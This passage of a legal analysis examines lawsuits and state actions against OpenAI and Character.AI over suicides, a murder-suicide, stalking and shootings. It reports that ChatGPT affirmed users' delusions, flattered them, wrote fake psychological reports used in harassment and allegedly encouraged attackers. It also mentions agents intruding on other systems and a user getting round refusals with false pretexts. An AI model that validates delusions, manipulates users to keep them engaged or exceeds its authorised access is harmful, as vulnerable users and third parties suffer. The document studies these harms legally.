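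OpenAI's use of Adam's history also weakens its defense because, according to the passage it quotes, the company learned of his earlier thoughts from his own messages. He had therefore told the product that he was vulnerable. Mathias Habib's family, by contrast, says he had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI cannot easily blame an illness, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen such a reaction to a discussion of Stoic philosophy. That argument is harder to make about what happened after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

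The logs are better evidence than courts usually have about a suicide. In *Nally*, the judges had to rely on what pastors and relatives remembered of private conversations. A log records the exact words and the time of each message. It can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a subject, whether the tone changed after an update, and how long the user and the chatbot heeded or ignored a warning.

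Both sides will still quote selectively from the logs. The Raines' complaint contains ChatGPT's most shocking replies, and OpenAI says the full history gives a different picture. A fair reading needs that history, along with the standing instructions and stored memories that shaped the replies. Users do not ordinarily see those instructions and memories in full. The logs also don't record what happened in the rest of the person's life. Adam told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help, but this is weak evidence of what those people heard or did, especially if ChatGPT had been encouraging him to think that only it understood him.

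### Terms of use

Under OpenAI's terms, users must not ask for advice about self-harm and should not treat the output as their "sole source of truth or factual information". The company relies on both provisions in its defense against the Raines' lawsuit.

Adam was sixteen, so the terms may not bind him. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs or representative can do it for him. For adults, California courts generally enforce a clear waiver of liability for ordinary negligence. In cases about dangerous sports, they have applied a dead person's waiver against the relatives who sue, so a waiver may still defeat a claim by a widow or parent who never clicked "agree". But a waiver does not cover gross negligence, fraud or intentional injury, and since the 1960s manufacturers have not been able to use one to escape strict liability to injured consumers.

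The provision about truth would have little effect here even if it were binding, because it concerns factual accuracy. Accuracy mattered in the case of Scott Winters and his blood clots, but Adam's parents say that ChatGPT deepened his despair and gave him dangerous information that was largely correct, not that he trusted a false statement.

OpenAI's ban on seeking advice about self-harm supports its misuse defence, but that defence requires the misuse to have been unforeseeable, and OpenAI had written detailed instructions for conversations about suicide. According to the Raines, it told the model never to leave a conversation about suicide, even though it forbade users to seek such advice. The ban is weak protection because OpenAI did not enforce it and few teenagers read the document that contains it. It could still be relevant to Adam's share of the fault, particularly if he got round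 ChatGPT's refusals by giving false reasons for his questions, as OpenAI says he did.

### Dividing the fault

Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California courts have reduced damages for the plaintiff's own fault in strict liability cases as well as negligence cases. In a suit over a death, the fault of the person who died reduces what the family receives. Jurors would compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience.

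It is unclear whether the suicide itself should count as the user's fault. Courts in several other states refuse to count it when the defendant had a duty to prevent it, since otherwise the duty would have little effect. The same reasoning applies if the defendant encouraged the suicide, but it applies less if the user deceived the chatbot to get information. *California cases to watch in 2026* quotes a lawyer, Yaghoubtil, who says that this type of litigation "has not been tested" and is interested in how juries will divide responsibility between companies and users.

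Relatives' own fault can also reduce their damages. OpenAI's statement that Adam's cries for help went unanswered may be relevant to causation, and jurors who believed it could also assign a percentage of the fault to his parents or to other people he had turned to. Each percentage would reduce what OpenAI owes for the family's loss of Adam's love and companionship.

How much each defendant pays depends on Proposition 51, a 1986 California law. Each firm at fault can be made to pay all the economic losses, such as hospital bills and lost earnings, apart from the plaintiff's own share, but only its own percentage of non-economic losses, such as pain and distress.

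Suppose the mania leaves the man in the invented case unable to return to work. A jury puts his economic losses at $2 million and his non-economic losses at $8 million. It finds the app company 50% at fault, the model firm 20%, and the man 30% because he stopped taking his lithium without asking his doctor.

| | Economic loss | Non-economic loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full losses | $2.0 million | $8.0 million | $10.0 million |
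| After deducting the man's 30% | $1.4 million | $5.6 million | $7.0 million |
| App company's share | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Model firm's share | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Model firm's bill if the app company cannot pay | $1.4 million | $1.6 million | $3.0 million |

If both firms are solvent, he receives $7 million. If the app company has no money or insurance, he can collect all of the remaining economic loss from the model firm but only that firm's 20% share of the non-economic loss. He then receives $3 million, although the jury's findings are the same.

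The man could recover the difference through strict liability. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a defective-bicycle case, a California appeal court held that Proposition 51 does not divide non-economic losses among firms that are strictly liable for supplying the same defective product. If the man proved that the model itself was a defective component that caused his injury, he could argue that the model firm owes the whole $7 million. The model firm would reply that the defect lay in the app company's memory feature, which it did not supply. If the app company is insolvent, the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product could therefore be worth $4 million to him.

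## Claims by people whom a chatbot user harmed

Suppose the man in the invented case, manic after stopping his lithium, had driven through a red light and hit a cyclist who had never used the app. To win damages from the app company, she would have to prove that its messages led him to stop taking lithium, as he would in his own claim. She would also have to show that the company should pay for an injury he caused to someone else. Her claim would be harder to win if he had hit her on purpose, because courts are reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime.

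A victim's claim does not fail just because she never used the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders, reasoning that they need more protection than buyers because they cannot inspect a product or choose a different one. A bystander has also not accepted any terms of use, and a jury will rarely find her at fault.

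The user's crime is the bigger obstacle. Under California's standard jury instructions, a crime breaks the chain of causation if the defendant proves that it could not reasonably have expected anyone to use the situation it created to commit that kind of crime. A plaintiff therefore wants evidence that the company could have foreseen violence against other people, because evidence about self-harm may not be enough.

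The crime can also reduce what a successful plaintiff collects. Suppose a victim's family has economic losses of $2 million and non-economic losses of $8 million, and a jury finds the killer 80% at fault and the chatbot company 20%. In California, a negligent company would owe at most $3.6 million under Proposition 51. In Florida, it might owe the full $10 million. The Florida Supreme Court held in 1997, in a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, that a negligent defendant cannot reduce the damages it owes by assigning fault to a criminal whose attack it should have foreseen. Florida has since changed that rule for property owners.

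### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o and believed that people close to him were spying on him. In chats he posted online, ChatGPT rated his risk of delusion "near zero" and accepted his claim that his mother had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car.

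Both estates have sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed in state court in San Francisco in December 2025. The law firm Edelson PC (2026) describes the bank's suit as the first wrongful death case to connect a chatbot with a homicide. The suit is now part of the coordinated California proceeding. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco later in December. The two estates make the same legal claims, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, but the bank's case centres on Adams's death and Lyons's on Soelberg's suicide.

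OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court give way to a very similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A jury could find that ChatGPT's design caused one death and not the other. Seeborg added that a failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew about, and the risk to Soelberg was not necessarily the same as that to his mother.

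The court ruled only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one. Hagens Berman, the firm representing Soelberg's estate, lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to mistake for a ruling that the claims are legally sound. There was no public sign of such a ruling in either suit by early December 2026.

Seeborg's point about warnings is a problem for Adams's estate. In its May 2025 account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI mentioned that the model fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse, but most of what the company had published concerned harm to users themselves. A warning would probably not have helped either, because Adams did not use ChatGPT and her son was in no state to heed a notice that it might confirm his delusions. Her estate has a better argument about design, because a model that challenged his beliefs could have helped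 without anyone reading a notice.

Soelberg's delusions help both estates prove causation. A man who kills his mother because he believes she is trying to kill him has not made the kind of free choice that usually breaks the causal chain. But he is still legally responsible. In *Polmatier v. Russ* (1988), Connecticut's highest court held a man liable for killing his father-in-law while insane. A jury in the bank's suit could therefore assign much of the fault to Soelberg. OpenAI can also argue that, by his own estate's account, his mental health began to decline in 2018, years before ChatGPT existed.

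### Doe v. OpenAI

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have read Soelberg's conversations before the killing. But an anonymous woman who sued in San Francisco in April 2026 says she told the company about the danger herself. The account below comes from her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which no court has tested. She had not seen the chat logs when she sued, so the complaint relies on what her former boyfriend sent her and what he wrote about his conversations.

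The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe after months of using GPT-4o that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. ChatGPT told him that his work had attracted "powerful forces" and treated helicopters near his home as surveillance. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also had ChatGPT write dozens of reports on her, styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

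On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated the user's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised for a mistake. Soon afterwards he wrote to the company's safety team with a link to one of the reports, which included Doe's full name. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, called him her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. A support employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. The user began leaving her threatening voicemails. In January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. In April a judge ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

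Two claims in the complaint's introduction go further than its details support, though the logs should settle both. The introduction says that ChatGPT encouraged his death threats, but the only specific example is that he used it to put one threatening message into code. It also says that the employee who restored the account in August reviewed conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". The screenshot showing that title dates from late September, so it does not prove what anyone could have seen in August.

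Four days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also told the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order temporarily protected her and did not find OpenAI liable. It put little burden on the company, which said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That statement is hard to reconcile with the email Doe says she sent in November and the reply she says she received.

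### Negligent entrustment

Doe's first claim is for negligent entrustment. Under this doctrine, a supplier can be liable for harm if they knew, or had reason to know, that the person they supplied was likely to use the thing dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man who was very drunk, and he shot his former girlfriend with it. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could recover damages from the shop.

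The doctrine suits Doe's complaint because it concerns what the supplier knew about one customer, so she can win without proving that ChatGPT is dangerous for everyone. OpenAI also had more control than K-Mart, which could not take the rifle back after the sale. OpenAI continued to supply ChatGPT every day and could have stopped at any time.

What OpenAI knew in August is debatable. Its automated system may have flagged the conversations by mistake, and an employee may have reviewed them and reasonably concluded that they had nothing to do with weapons. In November, however, OpenAI allegedly had the man's name and email address, a description of the harassment and an offer of more evidence from the victim. A jury could find the company careless from then on even if it had been right to restore the account. Doe could then recover only for harm that an earlier ban would have prevented, which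 includes the worst of the threats but not the months of reports before them.

The doctrine fits Doe's case less well in other ways. Courts developed it for physical objects, so OpenAI can repeat its argument that ChatGPT is a service. The traditional rule covers physical harm, but her complaint describes panic attacks, fear for her life and damage to her reputation and business, and no physical attack on her. She would also have to show that the man depended on ChatGPT for the harassment. He could have made threats without it, but probably could not have produced dozens of convincing clinical reports.

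### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Victims and relatives say ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan the attack. One of them, survivor Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

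OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss several of these suits. According to Law360, it argues that it had no duty to warn anyone and is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, in addition to its free speech and product arguments. No ruling on these motions was publicly known in early December 2026.

The argument about factual information rests on causation and policy. If the gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere in a few minutes, the attack would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Even if he could not, holding people liable for the misuse of true statements would threaten anyone who publishes a map or a chemistry textbook. Both points are strong when a complaint concerns a single answer.

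The company's defenses are weaker when the claim concerns a whole conversation. A student who asks when a building is busiest may just want a quiet table, but the same question is more alarming after a week of questions about guns and earlier campus shootings. A librarian who answered each question on a different day might never connect them. A chatbot with memory can have all of them available when it writes its next reply, so the company could design it to stop answering when the questions together suggest a planned attack. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a refusal would have prevented the attack or made it less deadly, which may be difficult because a determined person can search elsewhere.

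None of this answers the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, because encouragement is not factual information. OpenAI's argument about a duty to warn answers only the complaint that the company should have told the police or the university, not the complaint that the product itself made an attack more likely. For the second complaint, the plaintiffs can rely on the general Florida duty that Judge Conway applied in Megan Garcia's case.

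### The duty to warn an identifiable victim

The duty to warn comes from a killing in California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from abroad. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

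In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist might, for example, warn the victim or call the police. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable person. The duty does not extend to the public at large. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a teenager who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn every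 parent there.

A Florida appeal court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence, although the state now requires them to report some specific threats to the police. The Florida State plaintiffs therefore have less to gain from the comparison with therapists than plaintiffs in California do.

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is the clearest test of the comparison. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios of gun violence, but she later opened a second one. OpenAI staff had discussed telling the police, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation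 to contact them. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police.

Victims, their families and the province have sued OpenAI in federal court in California for negligence, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. The unredacted version of that motion became public on 7 December, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese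 technology site IT之家.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, in the motion, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer version. These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT drove her to violence, but they do little to answer the claim that OpenAI should have told the police in June, which depends on what its staff had already read. The families must still prove that a police visit eight months before the shooting would have prevented it.

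### Whether OpenAI resembles a therapist

An OpenAI reviewer's position differs from a therapist's in several respects. A therapist agrees to treat a patient, knows his history and can ask what he meant. A reviewer reads text from a stranger, and may not know the user's real name or whether he is writing a novel. Under *Tarasoff*, courts judge therapists by the standards of their profession, but people who review chatbot conversations have no comparable standards for predicting violence. OpenAI can also cite *Nally*, where the court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal man had no duty to get him professional help.

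On the other hand, OpenAI has an exact record of what the user wrote, whereas a therapist has notes and memory. The company can also cut off a user's access in seconds, while Poddar's psychologist had to ask the police to detain him. And unlike a therapist who only hears a patient's threat, the chatbot may also have contributed to the danger. ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that his mother really was plotting against him. A plaintiff who can prove something like that may not need *Tarasoff*, because the ordinary duty of care would apply.

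While a conversation is only stored on its servers, OpenAI is more like an email provider, which nobody expects to read its customers' emails. Once an employee has read a threat and discussed whether to call the police, the company is closer to the psychologist in *Tarasoff*. A duty that begins at that point, and covers only serious threats against an identifiable person, seems justified even though the company has no therapeutic relationship with the user. But it would give companies a reason to avoid reading conversations, so it works best alongside a separate duty to look for obvious danger.

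Even such a duty would do little for most of the present plaintiffs. No public evidence shows that Soelberg told ChatGPT he would kill his mother, or that any employee read his chats. Doe was identifiable, but she already knew that the man was dangerous and needed OpenAI to close his account more than she needed a warning. Employees reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, but the reports describe scenarios of gun violence and no named target, so OpenAI can rely on *Thompson*. Her case is the closest, and the full logs may show whether she mentioned the school or her family.

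OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user is also harder to meet than the legal threshold for therapists, because it requires the planned violence to be imminent. Poddar made his threat about two months before he killed Tarasoff, and it depended on her return from abroad. A company applying OpenAI's threshold might well not have reported him.

### False alarms and privacy

Dangerous users are rare, so even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose that 700 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users are planning serious violence. If software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, it flags 630 dangerous people and about 70,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If employees then read every flagged conversation, keep all 630 real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones, they would report about 700 harmless people to the police,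 and nearly half of all their reports would be correct. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a duty to report every automated flag would be a mistake. Human review would make the reports more accurate, but employees would read the private conversations of some 70,000 harmless people every week.

A false report can do serious harm by sending armed police to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or of someone with intrusive violent thoughts that he would never act on. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop mentioning such thoughts, including some it might have persuaded to see a doctor. Justice William Clark made a similar objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, predicting that the duty would discourage treatment and increase violence. The economist Griffin Edwards later estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about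 5%. This is a single study of state-level figures, and people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings save lives.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, restricts what some online services may disclose, but it lets them give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI relied on the Act when it asked Judge Jacqueline Corley to keep the chat excerpts in court papers secret. She refused on 3 December because the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, and she allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The law may not protect what users tell a chatbot in the way it protects what patients tell a doctor.

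Suspending an account is much less intrusive than calling the police. A harmless user loses a chatbot for a few days and can appeal, so courts could reasonably require weaker evidence for a duty to suspend than for a duty to call the police. This is another reason to think negligent entrustment is a better basis for many of these claims than the duty to warn. But suspension protects victims less, because a banned user can open a second account, as Van Rootselaar did, or switch to another company's chatbot. A court that imposed a duty to suspend would have to decide how hard a company must try to keep a banned user out.

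## Actions by US states and new US laws

Victims and families who sue OpenAI must connect a chatbot to a particular injury or death, which is usually the hardest thing for them to prove. State attorneys general can often avoid this burden by suing under consumer protection law, which lets them challenge a company's business practices, such as misleading advertisements or unfair design, without showing that those practices caused a particular injury or death.

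### What a state has to prove

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is a typical law of this kind. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state does not need a witness who believed an advertisement. A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. The state may have to prove some injury to show that a practice is unfair, but this can be a small injury to each of many people.

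Research on average effects is therefore more useful to a state than to a family. An experiment showing that guilt-inducing farewells keep people in an app longer is direct evidence about a practice a company uses on everyone, but it cannot explain one man's mania.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum total depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $200 million if the court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, but $10,000 if it treated a single advertising campaign as one violation. New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta equals 75,000 violations at that state's limit of $5,000 each.

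Injured users do not receive these penalties, so the man in the invented case would still have to sue to recover the cost of his hospital stay.

### Florida v. OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in Highlands County. Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer who writes about chatbot liability, describes the suit as the first by any state against OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts, and only some avoid the problem of proving causation.

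| Count | Claim | What Florida must show |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices | Practices that offend public policy and are unethical or substantially injurious |
| II | Unconscionable practices | Unreasonable terms that users had no meaningful choice about |
| III | Deceptive practices | Statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | Conduct that breaks the federal children's privacy law |
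| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | Carelessness, or reckless disregard for safety, that proximately caused harm |
| VII and VIII | Strict liability for design and for failure to warn | A defect or missing warning that proximately caused harm |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement about teenagers' safety that consumers relied on |
| X | Public nuisance | Harm to public health or to rights the whole community shares |

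Florida's deception claim looks the strongest because it concerns OpenAI's own marketing. The company told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which a court can compare with test results and internal warnings. Florida also objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission, but courts often dismiss such vague statements as ordinary sales talk. The First Amendment offers OpenAI little defense here because it does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

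Florida comes closest to alleging manipulation when it says that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions to win users' trust and keep them talking. It links this to the memory feature, which was on by default and, the state says, let the product simulate a personal connection. Florida also calls the use of first-person pronouns deceptive. That argument seems weak, because few adults infer from the word "I" that a product sold as AI is a person. The claim about emotional language is stronger, particularly when the users are children.

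Florida has added claims for negligence and strict liability, which allow it to seek damages, including punitive damages. For these claims, it must prove that ChatGPT caused harm to "the State of Florida and its citizens", which consumer protection law would not have required. OpenAI can object that people who suffered personal injuries must sue for themselves. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the Florida State University shooting, has already sued.

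Public nuisance traditionally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. States used it against opioid makers and won large settlements, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend the doctrine to the sale of a lawful product. Florida's courts don't have to follow that ruling. If they extend the doctrine, OpenAI could have to pay to reduce a danger across the state, regardless of who has been harmed so far.

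### The claim against Sam Altman

Florida names Altman in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. It alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review. Under Florida's consumer protection law, an executive can be liable for taking a direct part in an unfair or deceptive practice. Direct participation is easier to prove than the claim in the Raines' suit, which requires the family to connect Altman's decisions to their son's death.

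The best evidence that Altman took a direct part in any deception is that he publicly promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida contrasts this claim with the product's frequent errors. But the remark was about the model's abilities, not its safety, and OpenAI can argue that nobody took it literally.

Altman may also argue that a Florida court has no power over a Californian who acted for his company in California. Florida law often protects corporate officers in that position from being sued there, but not when they are personally accused of fraud or other intentional misconduct. The founders of Character.AI raised a similar objection in Megan Garcia's suit, but the case settled before the judge made a final ruling on it.

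### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon. A company can often do this when the two sides are citizens of different states, but the plaintiff here is a state, which is not a citizen of any state. OpenAI therefore needed the case to raise a question of federal law. It pointed to the count about children's data, which relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires parental consent before certain online services collect personal information from children under 13.

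Florida had disclaimed all federal claims in its complaint to prepare for this. On 10 July it asked Cannon to return the case and make OpenAI pay the state's costs, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). It argued that COPPA supplied only one of several reasons why OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the federal court agreed in September that it had no jurisdiction. The court also held that "complete preemption" did not apply, a doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one when Congress has taken over a whole field.

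The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides the count about children's data, because the Act forbids states to impose inconsistent liability. A federal appeals court in California rejected a similar argument from Google in 2023, reasoning that a state law forbidding the same conduct is not inconsistent with the Act. Florida's courts need not follow that decision, but it is sensible. The state will have more trouble with COPPA's requirement that the operator of a general-audience service actually know it is dealing with a child. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT and can get an account by entering a false birth date, but OpenAI could know that some children do this without knowing which users they are.

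### The request for an injunction

Back in state court, Uthmeier asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI before any trial. According to The Next Web's *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (2026), he wants the judge to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
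- stop the company from collecting young children's data without parental consent
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The demand about new models attracted the headlines but has the weakest connection to the lawsuit. Florida supports it with incidents in which OpenAI's software agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026), the state also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. Those incidents may justify regulation, but they provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT deceived consumers in Florida.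 A county judge may also hesitate to control what a Californian company develops for the world.

An order against prolonging conversations would address manipulation much more directly than a ban on chatbots using the first person, and OpenAI could comply with some of it by changing notifications and how sessions end. A first-person ban would regulate the wording of nearly every reply, so it would be far more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

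Uthmeier said that Altman should join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down". OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". No ruling on the injunction was publicly known as of early December 2026.

### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier had opened a separate criminal investigation in April, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman at Florida State University. Fortune (2026) reports that state prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes. The demand covers material since March 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility and says it gave the police information about the account after the shooting.

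Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". His office relied on a Florida rule under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be guilty of it as a principal, as if they had committed it themselves. The rule is hard to use here because jurors must also find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen.

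A company has no mind, so criminal law generally attributes to it the acts and intentions of people who work for it. The US Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1909. It applies when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, and some states also require the involvement of a senior manager for serious offences. Because ChatGPT is not an employee, prosecutors seeking to convict OpenAI as a principal to murder would need to show that someone at the company meant to help Ikner kill, and nothing made public suggests that anyone did.

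Uthmeier said his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". "Should have done" describes negligence, which is enough for a civil suit but not for guilt as a principal. He said he did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence might fit better, because it requires no intention to kill. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone at OpenAI showed a reckless disregard for human life and that this caused the deaths. Companies have faced such charges. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fire in one of its Pinto cars. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected power line started a wildfire. But no one else's crime led to the wildfire deaths. OpenAI would argue that Ikner's decision caused the deaths,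 and this argument is stronger in a criminal court, where jurors must resolve reasonable doubts in the defendant's favour.

Mondaq describes the investigation of OpenAI as one of the first attempts by a US state to explore whether an AI developer is criminally liable for violence its product allegedly facilitated. No charges against the company were publicly known in early December 2026. A convicted company normally pays a fine, and its executives can go to prison only if they are guilty themselves. The investigation may matter more for the documents it uncovers, since an internal warning about users who plan attacks could help civil plaintiffs if it became public.

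### Character.AI and the Federal Trade Commission

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, partly over the company's marketing of characters that seem real. Pennsylvania filed a narrower suit in May, alleging that a chatbot character told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Pennsylvania did not have to find a patient who had followed the character's advice, because practising medicine without a licence is unlawful even if nobody is hurt. Neither suit is known to have produced a judgment, and the company's bankruptcy has made any financial penalty harder to collect.

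Attorneys general have also acted without suing. In December 2025, several dozen of them warned the main chatbot companies in a letter that sycophantic and delusional replies might break state law. The letter has no legal force of its own, but it could matter in court because a company that received it will find it harder to argue that it neither knew nor should have known about the danger.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against unfair and deceptive practices, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement, use what people tell the chatbots, and limit harm to children. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A similar study of social media and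 video streaming began in December 2020 and did not produce a report until September 2024. No findings from the chatbot inquiry were publicly known in early December 2026, so plaintiffs cannot yet use it as evidence.

### The companion chatbot laws

*Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) points out that legislators can use Florida's suit to identify features of chatbots they might want to ban. Several states had already begun to legislate. Their laws set duties in advance, so a court does not have to work out from general principles what a reasonable company would have done.

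| Law | In force | Main duties | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm; tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human | The attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Maintain and publish a suicide protocol; disclose that the chatbot is AI where users might be misled; extra protection for known minors | Anyone injured by a violation |
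| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Disclosure and a suicide protocol; no manipulative engagement techniques with minors | The attorney general, and people who lose money or property |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 2027 | Disclosure and a suicide protocol; extra protection for minors | Anyone injured by a violation |

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, but a bereaved family cannot sue under the law.

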